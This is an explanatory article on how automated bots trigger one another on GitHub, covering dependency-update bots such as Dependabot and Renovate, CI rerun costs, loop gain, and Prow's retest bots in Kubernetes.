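# Bots interacting with bots on code hosting platforms, and what this predicts for AI agents

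## How bots act on a code hosting platform

A code hosting platform is a website where software projects store, discuss and change their code. The best known is GitHub, which Microsoft owns. People do much of the work there, and bots do a good deal of the rest. A bot is an account or program that acts without a person approving each action. It may propose, test, comment on or accept a change. GitHub records these actions and lets the records start other programs, so bots there have been triggering one another for years. This is usually intended, but it has sometimes gone wrong, and many of the failures were public. The result is an unusually long record of independent programs acting on each other's output. Coding agents, which are language-model systems that write code and propose changes with some autonomy, now use the same mechanisms.

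### From repository to merge

GitHub's *About repositories* defines a repository as the place that holds a project's code, its files and each file's revision history. Developers usually edit a branch, which is a parallel version of the code, rather than the main copy. They save their edits there as commits and push the commits to the platform. Someone without write access to the repository works in a fork, a copy under their own account. In both cases, the developer then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code that others can test and discuss line by line. The last stage in GitHub's *About pull requests* is the merge, which adds the change to its target branch, usually the main one.

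After a pull request is opened and before it is merged, continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests the proposed change. CI runs on a server, either one of GitHub's virtual machines or one that the project runs itself. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, the results appear in the pull request, and a change that passes is ready for a team member to review or merge.

An event is a recorded action on the platform, such as a comment, label, push or merge, that can start other automation. Some of that automation runs on outside servers, and GitHub sends them a message called a webhook when an event occurs. The rest runs as workflows, which are files in the repository that list an event and the commands to run when it happens. Workflows are part of GitHub Actions, a service GitHub opened to the public in November 2019. *How Do Software Developers Use GitHub Actions to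 Automate Their Workflows?* (Kinsman, Wessel and colleagues, 2021) describes a workflow in a Python package for gamma-ray astronomy that posts a welcome when a newcomer opens a first pull request.

### One dependency update, step by step

Suppose a project uses an outside package called my-dependency, whose authors publish version 2.4.1, a small fix to 2.4.0. The project has enabled Dependabot, GitHub's own bot that opens pull requests to update such packages.

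Dependabot reads the file that lists the project's packages and finds an entry that is out of date. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates*, the bot by default waits three days after a release before considering it, though security updates skip the wait. Dependabot then pushes a branch containing the new version number and opens a pull request. GitHub records a `push` event and a `pull_request` event of type `opened`.

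The `opened` event can start several workflows at once. One runs the tests. GitHub also publishes ready-made workflow files for Dependabot's pull requests: one adds a label, one approves the pull request, and one turns on auto-merge for patch updates (the smallest kind of version change) to a chosen package. The same event triggers all of these workflows, so one action by one bot has set off four programs. Adding the label creates another event, `labeled`, and some projects have further automation that sorts work by label.

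According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, the tests run against the code as it would look after the merge, not the branch alone. When they finish, GitHub records `check_run` and `check_suite` events of type `completed`. These events can start an app that reports the result. They can also start another workflow if an outside CI service ran the tests.

A review bot, which comments on or judges pull requests, then posts its findings. GitHub records a general comment as an `issue_comment` event, a comment on a particular line as `pull_request_review_comment`, and a verdict as `pull_request_review`. Any of these events can trigger other automation, so a comment can work as a command. *BotHawk* (2023), a study of bot detection, describes an app that posts a description of a financial transaction whenever a comment mentions the app by name. If the review bot's findings lead a person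 or program to push a correction to the branch, GitHub creates another `pull_request` event, of type `synchronize`. By default, this event starts every workflow that opening the pull request started, including tests.

The last step is auto-merge, which merges a pull request without a person's decision once all required reviews and checks pass, as GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes. It waits only for what the project has marked as required, so GitHub advises projects using these workflow files to require passing tests. With all the example files in place, an update can go from its release to the main branch without anyone reading it. For organisations that don't want this, GitHub (2022) added a setting that lets administrators stop workflows from creating or approving pull requests, to reduce the risk of changes reaching a protected branch without a second person's review.

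The merge produces a `pull_request` event of the type `closed` and a `push` to the main branch. The push can start a deployment or a new release. If other projects use this one as a package, the release puts their copies out of date, and the dependency bots in their repositories begin again from the first step.

### Whose name, whose permissions

Other programs react to a bot largely according to the account name attached to its actions. The harm a bot can do depends on its access token, a secret string it presents in place of a password. GitHub distinguishes bot accounts, which belong to apps, from machine users, which are ordinary accounts set aside for automation. A program can also run on somebody's personal account.

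| Arrangement | Name on the action | What the token reaches | How long the token lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub App acting for itself | The app's bot account, such as `dependabot[bot]` | Repositories that the installer selected, with the app's stated permissions | One hour |
| Workflow using its default token | `github-actions[bot]` | The workflow's own repository | Until the job ends, and never more than 24 hours |
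| Machine user | An ordinary username | What the account can reach, within the token's limits | As its owner sets, possibly without end |
| Program on a person's account | That person's username | What the person can reach, within the token's limits | Until it expires or someone revokes it |

GitHub's written rules assign responsibility most clearly for machine users. The terms of service in force since April 27, 2026 require a human to create such an account, accept the terms for it and take responsibility for its actions, even if several people direct it.

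Programs that act through personal accounts can be hard to distinguish from people. GitHub attributes each action to the user account that took it. According to GitHub's advice to developers, a GitHub App acting for a user leaves an indication that an app did the work, but an OAuth app, which a user authorises to act in their name, does not. A coding agent that holds its owner's personal token will therefore look like its owner to other bots.

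Many programs check an account's name to determine whether to react. Each of GitHub's example workflows first checks that the pull request's author is `dependabot[bot]`. That works well for one known app. A bot set to ignore every account of the type "Bot" will still react to a machine user and to a program running under a person's name.

Tokens vary widely in the access they give. A personal access token gives a bot its owner's access, minus any limits the owner sets. The "classic" version works on every repository the owner can access, but GitHub recommends a newer, fine-grained version that the owner can limit to chosen repositories and permissions. An OAuth app that only needs to read code must request a scope that also lets it edit the code and the repository's settings, so a bug in the app or a thief with its token could change them too. Administrators' settings also do not always work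 as expected. For example, Dependabot, once enabled, runs on GitHub Actions even where the organisation has turned Actions off.

### Three kinds of interaction

Bots can affect one another in three ways that are worth keeping apart.

- One bot triggers another when an event that the first produces starts the second. Example: Dependabot opens a pull request and a test workflow runs.
- Two bots work against each other when their rules call for different states of the same thing. Example: one bot adds a label to every old pull request and another removes any label that a maintainer did not add.
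- One bot multiplies another's output when it turns each item it receives into several. Example: a project publishes one automated release, and a dependency bot opens a pull request in each of 300 repositories that use it.

In real incidents, bots often both trigger each other and undo each other's work. If one bot keeps adding a label and another keeps removing it, they are usually triggering each other, since each change is an event. But two bots that run nightly can undo each other's work indefinitely without either one reacting to an event, and such a conflict is easy to miss because it is so slow.

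### Loop gain

Whether a chain of automated events dies out depends mainly on the average number of further automated events that each event sets off. We call this number loop gain, or g, after the term engineers use for feedback in circuits.

Start with one event. On average it sets off g more. Each of those sets off g in turn, which makes g² in the next round, then g³, and so on. If g is below 1, the expected total, counting the first event, is

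1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

The total is 2 events at g = 0.5, 10 at g = 0.9 and 100 at g = 0.99. The same increase in g adds far more events when g is already close to 1. If a project adds a bot that raises g by 0.1, the total rises from 2 to 2.5 when g starts at 0.5, but from about 9 to 100 when g starts at 0.89.

When the gain g is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value. A particular chain may still stop by chance, but nothing inside the system guarantees that it will. Two bots that answer every comment with exactly one comment have a gain of 1, and they will continue until something outside them intervenes. A rate limit only slows the chain, and the ordinary limit for a user's token, 5,000 requests an hour, still allows a great many comments. A stop rule ends the chain by halting automation at a preset limit and handing the matter to a person. A design that forces g to zero along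 one path also ends it. GitHub does this by keeping most events made with a workflow's default token from starting further workflows.

The formula assumes that the gain, g, is constant, but it varies by type of event and by repository. In the dependency update above, the opening event set off four programs, which looks like a gain of 4, but the chain ended because most of the later events set off nothing. Gain can also change with load if slow or failing machines prompt bots to try again, so a system with a gain well below 1 on a quiet day can go above 1 when machines are struggling. Events also differ in the resources they use. A comment takes a second of somebody's attention, while a test run takes perhaps an hour of server time.

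Estimating g from past chains can also mislead in a less obvious way. In a finished chain, earlier events triggered every event except the first. A chain of ten events therefore contains nine triggered events, an average of 0.9 per event. This average is below 1 for any finished chain, whatever the underlying rules, so a log containing only finished chains cannot show that a set of bots is safe. The formula is useful for sorting cases and for seeing which change to a system would matter, but not for forecasting the size of a particular incident.

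### What counts as evidence

Platform logs come closest to direct observation. GitHub publishes a stream of public events, which researchers have archived. *Do Bots Modify the Workflow of GitHub Teams?* (2021) used one such archive, GHTorrent. Logs record the order of actions and the accounts that took them. They are weaker evidence of cause, since two events a few seconds apart may be unrelated, and they don't reliably show which accounts are bots. The 2021 study found 4,815 accounts with "bot" in the username, but a manual check of 612 confirmed only 424, about 70%, as bots. Searching by name can also miss bots, since *Bot Detection in GitHub Repositories* (2022) describes some whose names and profiles give no sign that they are bots. Any count of bot activity on GitHub therefore depends partly on how the researchers identified bots.

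Mining studies draw statistics from the records of many repositories. Wessel, Vargovich and colleagues (2022), in *GitHub Actions*, found that 1,489 of the 5,000 most popular repositories, about 30%, used Actions. They also compared pull requests in 662 active projects over the 12 months before and after adoption, and found that projects rejected more pull requests afterward and took longer to accept the others. The study's scale is a strength, but its monthly totals and medians can show only that a project changed around the time it automated, not which program triggered which. Kinsman and colleagues had earlier found Actions in only 3,190 of 416,266 repositories, under 1%. The later study's rate is almost forty times higher, probably in large part because it sampled the most popular projects instead of a broad collection.

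Most of what is known about the burden bots create comes from maintainers, the people who run projects and decide which changes to accept. *Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub* (2022) draws on a survey of 205 contributors and 23 maintainers and on interviews with 21 practitioners, who complained, among other things, of bots that open numerous pull requests or leave dozens of comments in a row. *Don't Disturb Me* (2021) also relies on practitioners' accounts. These accounts, and the threads in which maintainers argue about a misbehaving bot, are good evidence that a failure happened and of how it affected the people involved, but poor evidence of how often failures happen, because people rarely open threads about bots that work properly.

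Product documentation shows what the platform permits and what its designers wanted to prevent, but not whether anyone uses a feature or whether a safeguard works. It also goes out of date quickly. Pull requests from `github-actions[bot]` could not run CI at all until the change described in GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026), which lets them run it if a person with write access approves. An incident from 2021 therefore has to be interpreted under the rules that applied at the time.

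## Dependency bots and the pull requests they pile up

Dependency bots have long been among the busiest programs on GitHub, and they cause trouble mostly because they open too many pull requests. A maintainer can usually deal with one update quickly, but twenty open at once can set off more than two hundred test runs, even if every update is harmless.

### From Greenkeeper to Dependabot and Renovate

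Developers tend not to update an outside package once it works. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He et al., 2022) cites an earlier finding that 81.5% of 4,600 Java projects on GitHub still used outdated packages. Old packages accumulate known security holes, and the longer a project waits to update, the more it has to change at once.

The software company Neighbourhoodie launched Greenkeeper, one of the first dependency bots, in 2015. It served projects that use npm, the main package system for JavaScript. The first version pinned every package to an exact version and opened a pull request for every new release. Neighbourhoodie's *10 Years Since Greenkeeper* (2025) reprints a company update from that first year, when the bot had sent more than 20,000 pull requests in about ten weeks and some users already found the number off-putting.

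The company responded by redesigning the bot. An npm project can accept a range of versions of a package, such as any release from 1.0.0 up to but not including 2.0.0, so it can receive new releases in that range without a pull request. Greenkeeper began testing each of these releases on a separate branch and reporting it only if the tests failed.

Mirhosseini and Parnin studied the dependency bot Greenkeeper in 2017 and found that projects using it updated their packages 1.6 times as often as projects without any tool. But developers merged only 32% of its pull requests, as He and colleagues recount. The bot opened too many of them, and once an update had broken a project's code, its developers distrusted later ones.

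Two competitors appeared in the same year, Renovate in January and a preview of Dependabot in May. Renovate's creator, Rhys Arkins, wanted a free program that people could run themselves. In SurviveJS's interview *renovate*, he said he preferred to lock every package at an exact version and upgrade only after the tests passed. The developer Bahmutov had a different complaint about Greenkeeper. *Painless Dependency Upgrades with Renovate App* reports Bahmutov's count for one small project, where 9 of the 15 closed pull requests were package updates. Greenkeeper had no option to merge small updates automatically once the tests passed, so a person had to merge each one.

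GitHub bought Dependabot in 2019. By July of that year, developers had merged a million of its pull requests, according to GitHub's *One million Dependabot pull requests merged* (2019). GitHub built the bot into the platform in June 2020. Greenkeeper closed the same month and its team joined Snyk, a security company. Dependabot opened over 75 million pull requests in 2022, according to *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (2025).

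### False alarms from broken tests

Greenkeeper's redesign was based on the assumption that a failed test meant a bad release. *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch* (Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this was true, using 93,196 issues that Greenkeeper had opened in 9,632 projects over four years. An issue is a numbered thread for discussing a problem.

The paper's headline figure is that Greenkeeper opened half of all issues in the projects that used it, measured per project and counted from the bot's first report. That share falls to 41.7% in projects with at least the median number of issues. If all the projects' issues are pooled, including those from before they adopted the bot, Greenkeeper's share is only about 14%. The bot could easily be the main source of issues in a small project, but it was usually a minor source in a large one.

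Greenkeeper wrote 96.8% of the comments on the issues it opened. Developers commented on 9.3% of those issues, compared with 74.6% of other issues in the same projects.

About one in five of those developer comments called the report a false alarm, but developers didn't comment on nine in ten reports, so that rate may not hold for all reports. Greenkeeper's automatic follow-up tests give a better estimate. After opening a report, Greenkeeper usually restored the last working version of the package and reran the tests, which should have passed if the new release had caused the failure. They passed only 32% of the time, so in more than half of all reports, the tests failed both with the new release and without it.

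Rombaut and colleagues read the build logs for 381 of these second failures. The causes were ordinary ones:

- 17.6% were syntax errors, style violations or other breaches of the project's own rules.
- 13.6% were failures in the project's own test cases, some of them possibly flaky tests, which sometimes fail and sometimes pass on the same code.
- 13.4% came from incompatible versions of Node (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser), npm or another package.
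- 5.2% were timeouts or network faults, and 2.4% were missing or invalid credentials.

The rest included missing files, packages that threw errors of their own, and security checks that failed the build.

Greenkeeper relied only on whether tests passed or failed, so it reported a broken test system as a broken package. A project with one bad credential could get a separate report for each package that published a release. While a report stayed open, each new release of that package triggered another test run and another comment. This happened to 38% of reports, and in about four-fifths of those, every later release also failed the tests.

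Rombaut and colleagues recommend that bots distinguish failures caused by an update from those that existed before it. Testing the main branch first would identify many of the earlier failures and requires one extra run, although a flaky test could still pass there and fail on the update.

### What projects gain, and why some leave

In a study of Dependabot, He and colleagues asked whether it keeps packages current and what developers think of it. They selected 1,823 active projects that had each merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests, collected 540,665 pull requests up to February 2022, and surveyed 131 developers.

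Their measure of currency was technical lag. For each package that a project uses directly, take the number of days between the release date of the version in use and the release date of the latest version. The project's lag is the average:

lag = (1/n) × Σ max(0, date of latest release − date of release in use)

A project with one current package and one that is 30 days behind has a lag of 15 days.

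In 613 npm projects, the mean lag was 49.0 days when the project adopted Dependabot and 25.4 days three months later. The median fell from 14.0 days to 3.6. But the mean had already fallen by about as much in the three months before adoption, from 73.7 days. Many projects probably turned the bot on in the middle of a clean-up. A regression by He and colleagues that allows for the earlier trend still shows a drop of 31 days at adoption. It does not control for other changes the projects made at the time, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The bot probably helps, and over 90% of the surveyed developers thought it did.

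Dependabot also tries to address distrust with a compatibility score, the percentage of other projects' CI runs that passed when they made the same update. The score lets projects benefit from each other's tests, but only 3.4% of the pull requests had one. Most version changes had too few CI results to produce a score, with fewer than 1,000 of 167,053 having more than 50. Developers seem to have taken some notice of the scores that existed, merging 30% of pull requests with a score under 80% and 80% of those with a perfect score.

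Survey respondents were more divided about fatigue than the complaints suggest. About 31% agreed that Dependabot often opens more pull requests than they can handle, while 47% disagreed. Projects' changes to their settings point more clearly to fatigue. Most projects started with daily checks, and over a third of the configurations allowed more open pull requests than the default of five. But 62.5% of the changes made to that limit more than 90 days after adoption lowered it.

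Some of these pull requests updated packages that are released together. Dependabot opened 11,833 for one part of a popular TypeScript checking tool and 10,917 for another, although all the tool's parts share a single version number. Of the 1,823 projects, 206 (11.3%) had dropped Dependabot. Among the 27 that gave reasons, nine complained of too many notifications, seven of the lack of grouped updates, and three of the cost of CI. Most of the projects that left, 122 of the 206, switched to Renovate, another dependency bot, which already offered grouping.

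### Merge rates, then and now

Writers on bots most often repeat the figures from *Bots Don't Mind Waiting, Do They?* (Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues, 2021). The paper covers 20.6 million pull requests from January 2019 to May 2020, with a gap of about six months in the data. Bots opened a third of them, and 37.38% of the bots' pull requests were merged, compared with 72.53% of people's.

Wyrich and colleagues identified 4,654 bot accounts, but the four busiest opened more than 80% of the bots' pull requests. Three of those four belonged to Dependabot, its preview version and Renovate. As they point out, their comparison of bot and human pull requests therefore largely compares package updates with everything else people do.

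Some updates go unmerged without a maintainer rejecting them. If a newer version appears before anyone acts, Dependabot closes its old pull request and opens another. Alfadel and colleagues, cited by Rombaut and colleagues, studied Dependabot's security updates and found that the bot had closed 94% of the unmerged pull requests. Newer versions had replaced half of the unmerged updates. If a package publishes four releases before a maintainer looks, the pull requests can count as three failures and one success, even if the maintainer is happy with the package and the bot.

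More recent figures come from narrower samples. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) covers Galaxy, a system for running scientific analyses. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (Alam, Roy and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,411 pull requests in nf-core, a collection of shared analysis programs used mainly in biology.

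| Sample | People | Dependabot | Renovate | Bots in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of GitHub, 2019–2020 (Wyrich and colleagues) | 72.53% | – | – | 37.38% |
| Active projects using Dependabot, to February 2022 (He and colleagues) | – | 70.13% (non-security) | – | – |
| Galaxy, published 2026 | 88.74% | 68.61% | – | 63.72% (all except Dependabot) |
| nf-core, published 2026 (Alam and colleagues) | 96.93% | 72.13% | 98.46% | 51.94% (all except Dependabot and Renovate) |

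Dependabot's merge rate is close to 70% in all three samples that report it, about twice the old figure of 37% for bots in general. This doesn't prove that rates have improved, because the samples differ. The study by He and colleagues included only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot updates, and the two scientific communities are unusually well organised, while the old figure includes abandoned repositories where nobody merges anything. Still, it would be wrong to quote 37% as the current chance that a maintained project accepts a bot's update. In nf-core, Renovate's rate is even slightly higher than people's, which suggests that the setup and the type of change matter more than whether the author is a bot.

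The old study also found that people took hours to respond to a bot but minutes to respond to a person. That gap has nearly disappeared in Galaxy, where the median time to merge was 0.29 days for people and 0.33 days for Dependabot. Bots opened about a tenth of Galaxy's pull requests, far below the third that Wyrich and colleagues found across GitHub. However, data from one community can't show whether the share has fallen elsewhere.

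*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent evidence on how many pull requests Dependabot opens. In 1,462 of GitHub's most popular repositories, it opened 95,516 version updates between July 2025 and April 2026, an average of 65 per repository, or between six and seven a month. The median was 54 among the 135 repositories that had set a waiting period before updates and 19 among the others. In about a fifth of the repositories, nobody merged any Dependabot pull requests during that period.

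Merge rates also leave out updates that never pass through a pull request. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) followed security fixes in Maven, a package system for Java. Of 1,677 cases in which a project adopted a fix, 41.7% had no linked pull request or issue. In a smaller sample of cases with a linked pull request or issue, projects adopted the fix in 9 days when a bot had opened it and 89 days when a developer had. Some of that difference may come from the kind of project that runs a bot, but it is large, and it is the main reason to tolerate the number of pull requests that bots open.

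### Twenty updates and one lockfile

The work created by a pile of updates depends on how the updates affect one another. Suppose twenty packages publish new releases and a bot opens a pull request for each, on its own branch. Each pull request makes a different edit to the same file, the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every package the project installs, including indirect dependencies.

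A maintainer merges the first. The other nineteen edits no longer fit the main branch, so the bot has to rebase them, which means redoing each edit on top of the new main branch. Each rebase is a push to an open pull request, so the tests start again. After the second merge, eighteen need the same treatment. The total number of CI runs is

20 + 19 + 18 + … + 1 = (20 × 21)/2 = 210.

Only 20 of these runs come directly before a merge. The next merge makes each of the other 190 out of date. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, so 40 updates would need 820 runs, nearly four times as many.

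This is close to a worst case, because edits to distant parts of a lockfile sometimes combine without conflict, and a bot that rebases only after a conflict would leave those branches alone. But the three projects that left Dependabot over CI costs blamed its automatic rebasing, and one developer in the survey by He and colleagues described merging one of three open updates and then waiting 15 minutes for the bot to resolve the conflicts. At that pace, twenty updates would involve nineteen waits, or almost five hours.

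The loop gain falls from nineteen rebases for the first merge to none for the last. The process can be very wasteful, but it can't run forever on a fixed set of updates, because every merge removes one pull request. Auto-merge saves a person from waiting but doesn't change the total number of rebases.

The simplest remedy is a limit on how many pull requests the bot may have open. With a limit of five, the bot opens five and the tests run five times. The first merge leaves four to rebase and makes room for one new update, so there are five more runs. The same happens after each of the first fifteen merges. Then the supply is exhausted, and the last merges cause 4, 3, 2 and 1 runs:

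5 + (15 × 5) + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 90.

For n updates and a limit of k open pull requests, the total is kn − k(k − 1)/2 runs. With k fixed, this grows in proportion to n rather than n². A bot that adds new pull requests only at its next scheduled check needs even fewer runs. Four batches of five need 15 runs each, or 60 in all, but with weekly checks they take four weeks.

| Arrangement for twenty updates | CI runs | Main cost |
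|---|---|---|
| All open at once | 210 | Test machines and waiting |
| At most five open, refilled after each merge | 90 | Fifteen updates start out of sight |
| Five at each scheduled check | 60 | Some updates wait for several checks |
| One open at a time | 20 | One stuck update blocks the rest |
| One grouped update | 1 if it passes | One bad update blocks nineteen good ones |

### What the remedies cost

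A limit on open pull requests reduces work, but it also hides updates that are waiting. In January 2026 a contributor to the open-source query engine DataFusion (2026) noticed that Dependabot had not opened all the expected updates. It had stopped because five were already open. The contributor proposed raising the limit to 15, a number "chosen arbitrarily". In the example above, that would raise the total to 195 runs, nearly as many as with no limit. A project that ignores its five open pull requests gets no pull request for a sixth package, however out of date it is. Dependabot counts security updates separately, with a fixed limit of ten, which reduces the risk of missing one but does not remove it.

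Grouping updates reduces the number of pull requests the most. Dependabot has offered it for version updates since August 2023, when GitHub's *Grouped version updates for Dependabot are generally available* (2023) announced that projects could combine updates by name or type. GitHub added grouping both to reduce volume and because some packages work only if they are updated together. GitHub's *A faster way to manage version updates with Dependabot* (2023) gives Angular, a framework for web applications, as an example. Separate pull requests for such packages can each fail even when the combined change works.

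The drawback of grouping is that one bad update can make the whole group fail. If each of twenty updates has an independent 1% chance of breaking the tests, the group passes 82% of the time. If the chance is 5%, it passes only 36% of the time. The failure message may not show which update is responsible. If only one is, and the updates can be separated, a maintainer can find it by testing half the group, then half of the suspect half, and so on, which takes about five more runs. That is still far fewer than 210 runs, but a person now has to do the work, and the good updates wait until it is done.

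Projects therefore often leave risky updates out of grouped pull requests. In May 2026, *chore(deps): batch Dependabot bumps into a weekly grouped PR* (anegg0, 2026) moved one project from daily separate updates to a weekly group for minor and patch releases. Major releases, which are the most likely to break something, still get their own pull requests. This seems the best compromise for most projects, since it groups the updates that usually pass.

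Checking for updates less often also reduces the number of pull requests. If a package publishes four releases in a month, a monthly check finds one update where a daily check might find four. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* recommends combining less frequent checks with grouping, and describes how the open-source project GCToolkit replaced daily single updates with a monthly batch for each package system. But the bot is meant to keep packages current, and with monthly checks a new release waits about two weeks on average before the bot proposes it, several times the median lag of 3.6 days in the projects that He and colleagues followed. Under both arrangements, security updates follow a separate, faster path, and for ordinary updates a two-week wait is rarely a problem.

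A project can also avoid rebasing open branches until it needs to. *Managing dependencies*, from the software team at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, tells developers to stop Renovate from rebasing after every commit in certain repositories that have a commit queue. The queue rebases and retests each change just before it merges, so the bot's rebases had only added to the testing load. Without them, twenty updates that do not conflict need 40 test runs, one when each opens and one in the queue. Turning off the rebases helps much less when the updates all change the same lines of a lockfile, because a person or a tool must still resolve the conflicts.

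Finally, Dependabot now stops opening pull requests in repositories where nobody responds to them. This simple stop rule does little harm in abandoned projects, but when maintainers are merely busy, it removes the reminder to update just as their packages start to go out of date.

### Two bots on one repository

Some projects run two bots, and each bot's limit counts only its own pull requests. If two bots offer the same twenty updates without limits, forty pull requests are open at the start. If the other bot closes its duplicate after each merge, the number of runs is 40 + 38 + 36 + … + 2 = 420. That is twice the number for one bot, and the project's packages are no more current at the end.

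The UK Ministry of Justice's *014* (2020), a short decision record, describes Dependabot and Renovate both opening pull requests for the same packages in the ministry's repositories. The ministry chose Dependabot because it was simpler and part of GitHub, and turned off some of Renovate's updates in six repositories. The record still described the switch-off as temporary when the ministry last reviewed it in July 2025.

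In May 2026, Dependabot and Renovate each opened a pull request on the same day for the same security fix in a package called in-toto-golang (Aureliolo, 2026, *chore: disable Renovate vulnerabilityAlerts*). Both had responded correctly to the same public warning, but, as Aureliolo explained, "The two bots don't coordinate". Aureliolo turned off Dependabot's automatic security fixes and Renovate's special handling of security fixes, so that these fixes would arrive in Renovate's weekly batches.

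This ended the duplication, but a security fix could now wait until Saturday. Gemini Code Assist, a Google review bot, warned in a comment that the change would also remove the security label, so people might overlook the fixes. It suggested keeping the label and changing only the schedule, which was sensible but would not have removed the delay. Aureliolo merged the original version.

The Rubin Observatory runs three dependency bots and avoids most duplication by assigning each one different updates. Dependabot updates GitHub Actions, Docker base images (ready-made systems that software runs on) and Python libraries. Renovate updates the files that describe how services are deployed. Neophile, which the observatory wrote itself, covers Python applications with fixed package versions. According to the team's instructions, Renovate could do everything Dependabot does, but the team prefers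 Dependabot where it is good enough because it is GitHub's own bot and unlikely to disappear. The team also turns Renovate on only in selected repositories, because it would otherwise produce "a lot of spam". The bots don't enforce this division of work, so people have to maintain it.

*Dependency management bots in open-source systems* (Erlenhov et al., 2022) traced five dependency bots through 93 projects and found that 72 of the projects (77%) had used at least two. Usually the project had switched from one bot to another. The 54 projects that used exactly two had both active in about 14% of the months, with a median overlap of two months. Only four projects had used four bots, and these had two or more running in 56% of the months. The sample probably exaggerates how often projects use several bots, because Erlenhov et al. drew it from separate lists of each bot's users, which gave a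 project with several bots several chances of selection. But a short trial followed by a switch is plausible, and it fits the many moves from Dependabot to Renovate.

In these cases, the bots duplicate work rather than conflict with each other. Both propose updating the same package to the same new version, so the waste ends once a maintainer merges either pull request and makes the other unnecessary.

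With different settings, two bots could repeatedly undo each other's edits to the same file. One might pin exact versions while the other restores ranges. None of the projects above reports this, and without auto-merge the bots could only keep proposing their edits until a maintainer intervened.

These bots come closest to direct conflict when a project installs Renovate. He et al. note that Renovate's first pull request deletes Dependabot's configuration file. If a maintainer merges it, Dependabot stops offering version updates and does not restore the file. But Dependabot's security updates do not depend on that file, so a project that has switched to Renovate can still get two pull requests, one from each bot, the next time one of its packages has a security hole.

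## Bots that order other bots to rerun tests

Dependency bots cause extra test runs by changing code. Kubernetes and OpenShift also have bots that order reruns on unchanged code, because a test that failed once may pass the next time. Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across many machines, and OpenShift is Red Hat's commercial product based on it. Both projects test changes with Prow, a CI system that takes commands from pull request comments.

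### From failed test to merge

A rerun bot posts a comment such as `/retest`. Prow reads the comment as a command and runs the tests. Tide, a Prow program that dates from 2017, merges the pull request once all required tests pass.

OpenShift's rerun bot posts the command `/retest-required` from the account `openshift-ci-robot`, according to OpenShift's *Retester*. In Kubernetes, one account runs the tests and merges the code, according to its profile, Kubernetes' *k8s ci robot*. A second account orders the reruns. According to its profile, Kubernetes' *k8s triage robot*, its job is whatever an older account, fejta-bot, used to do.

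A full cycle runs as follows:

1. Reviewers approve a pull request, and labels that record the approval make it eligible for merging.
2. Tide checks whether the tests passed against the latest version of the main branch. If the results are older than that, it runs the tests again.
3. One required job (a set of tests that Prow runs together) fails, and Tide drops the pull request from its pool of candidates.
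4. The rerun bot finds an approved pull request with a failed required job and posts its comment.
5. GitHub sends the comment to Prow in a webhook. Prow checks that the pull request has permission to use the test machines, selects the jobs and starts them.
6. Prow reports the results on the pull request. If a job failed, the cycle goes back to step 4. If all passed, Tide can merge, unless another pull request merged first, which sends this one back to step 2.

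Pull requests often return to step 2 in a busy repository. According to Prow's *Tide*, any merge sends every other pull request in the pool back to wait for new tests, because the old results apply to an older main branch. This could multiply test runs, as twenty open dependency updates do. Tide avoids most of these extra runs by testing several pull requests together as a batch, or only the one with the highest priority, rather than everything in the pool.

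In step 5, Prow runs tests only if, among other conditions, "the comment is not a bot comment". This check probably covers only comments from Prow's own account, which would prevent Prow from triggering itself while still allowing other bots to request reruns. According to an older Kubernetes guide, some parts of Prow ignore events from the account that runs them, so the guide recommends using a different bot account for merging or rerunning tests.

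Which command the bot posts also matters. KubeVirt, a project for running virtual machines on Kubernetes, set up automatic merging for Dependabot's pull requests, with a bot that commented `/retest-required`, but the comment had no effect. Hiller (2026) explained in *Prow test commands* that this command reruns only required jobs that have failed, and that Prow does not automatically test pull requests from outsiders, including Dependabot. No jobs had run, so there were no failed jobs to rerun, and the bot needed to post `/test all` instead.

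### Why projects automated reruns

Suppose a project requires ten jobs, and each passes 95% of the time when the change is correct. If the failures are independent, all ten pass with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of correct changes fail at least one job. Somebody then has to come back, see that the failure is unrelated to the change, and order another run.

Crickenberger (2018) reported in *Machines Can Do The Work* that Kubernetes tests took 40 to 50 minutes and gave consistent results 75% of the time. If a correct change passes 75% of the time and each attempt takes 45 minutes, a project that tests and merges one pull request at a time can merge 24 a day, compared with 32 if its tests were perfectly reliable.

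How much a rerun helps depends on which jobs it repeats. According to Prow's documentation, `/retest` reruns failed jobs and starts any automatic jobs that have not yet run. KubeVirt once had to rerun every job, and Mohr, in *Allow rerunning only failed test lanes*, asked for a command like the one in Kubernetes. Rerunning only the failed jobs makes a sound change much more likely to pass. If there are ten independent jobs and each passes a sound change 95% of the time, the probability that the change has passed after k attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.95¹⁰)ᵏ when every job reruns and (1 − 0.05ᵏ)¹⁰ when only the failed ones do.

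| Attempts, including the first | Every job runs again | Only failed jobs run again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 94% | 99.9% |

Rerunning every job takes an average of 16.7 job runs per sound change, and rerunning only failed jobs takes 10.5. The gap widens when test machines are overloaded. If the load lowers each job's pass rate from 95% to 90%, rerunning every job takes 28.7 runs, which adds to the load, while rerunning only failed jobs takes 11.1. When machines are overloaded, reruns are therefore much less likely to cause further reruns if a project repeats only failed jobs.

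These figures assume independent failures. A network outage can fail all ten jobs at once, and an immediate rerun will probably fail as well.

### When the bot stops

If a change is broken, its tests fail every time. Each failure triggers a comment ordering a rerun, and the rerun fails too, so the loop gain is 1 and the cycle doesn't stop on its own. Reviewers have already approved the pull request, so there may be nobody watching.

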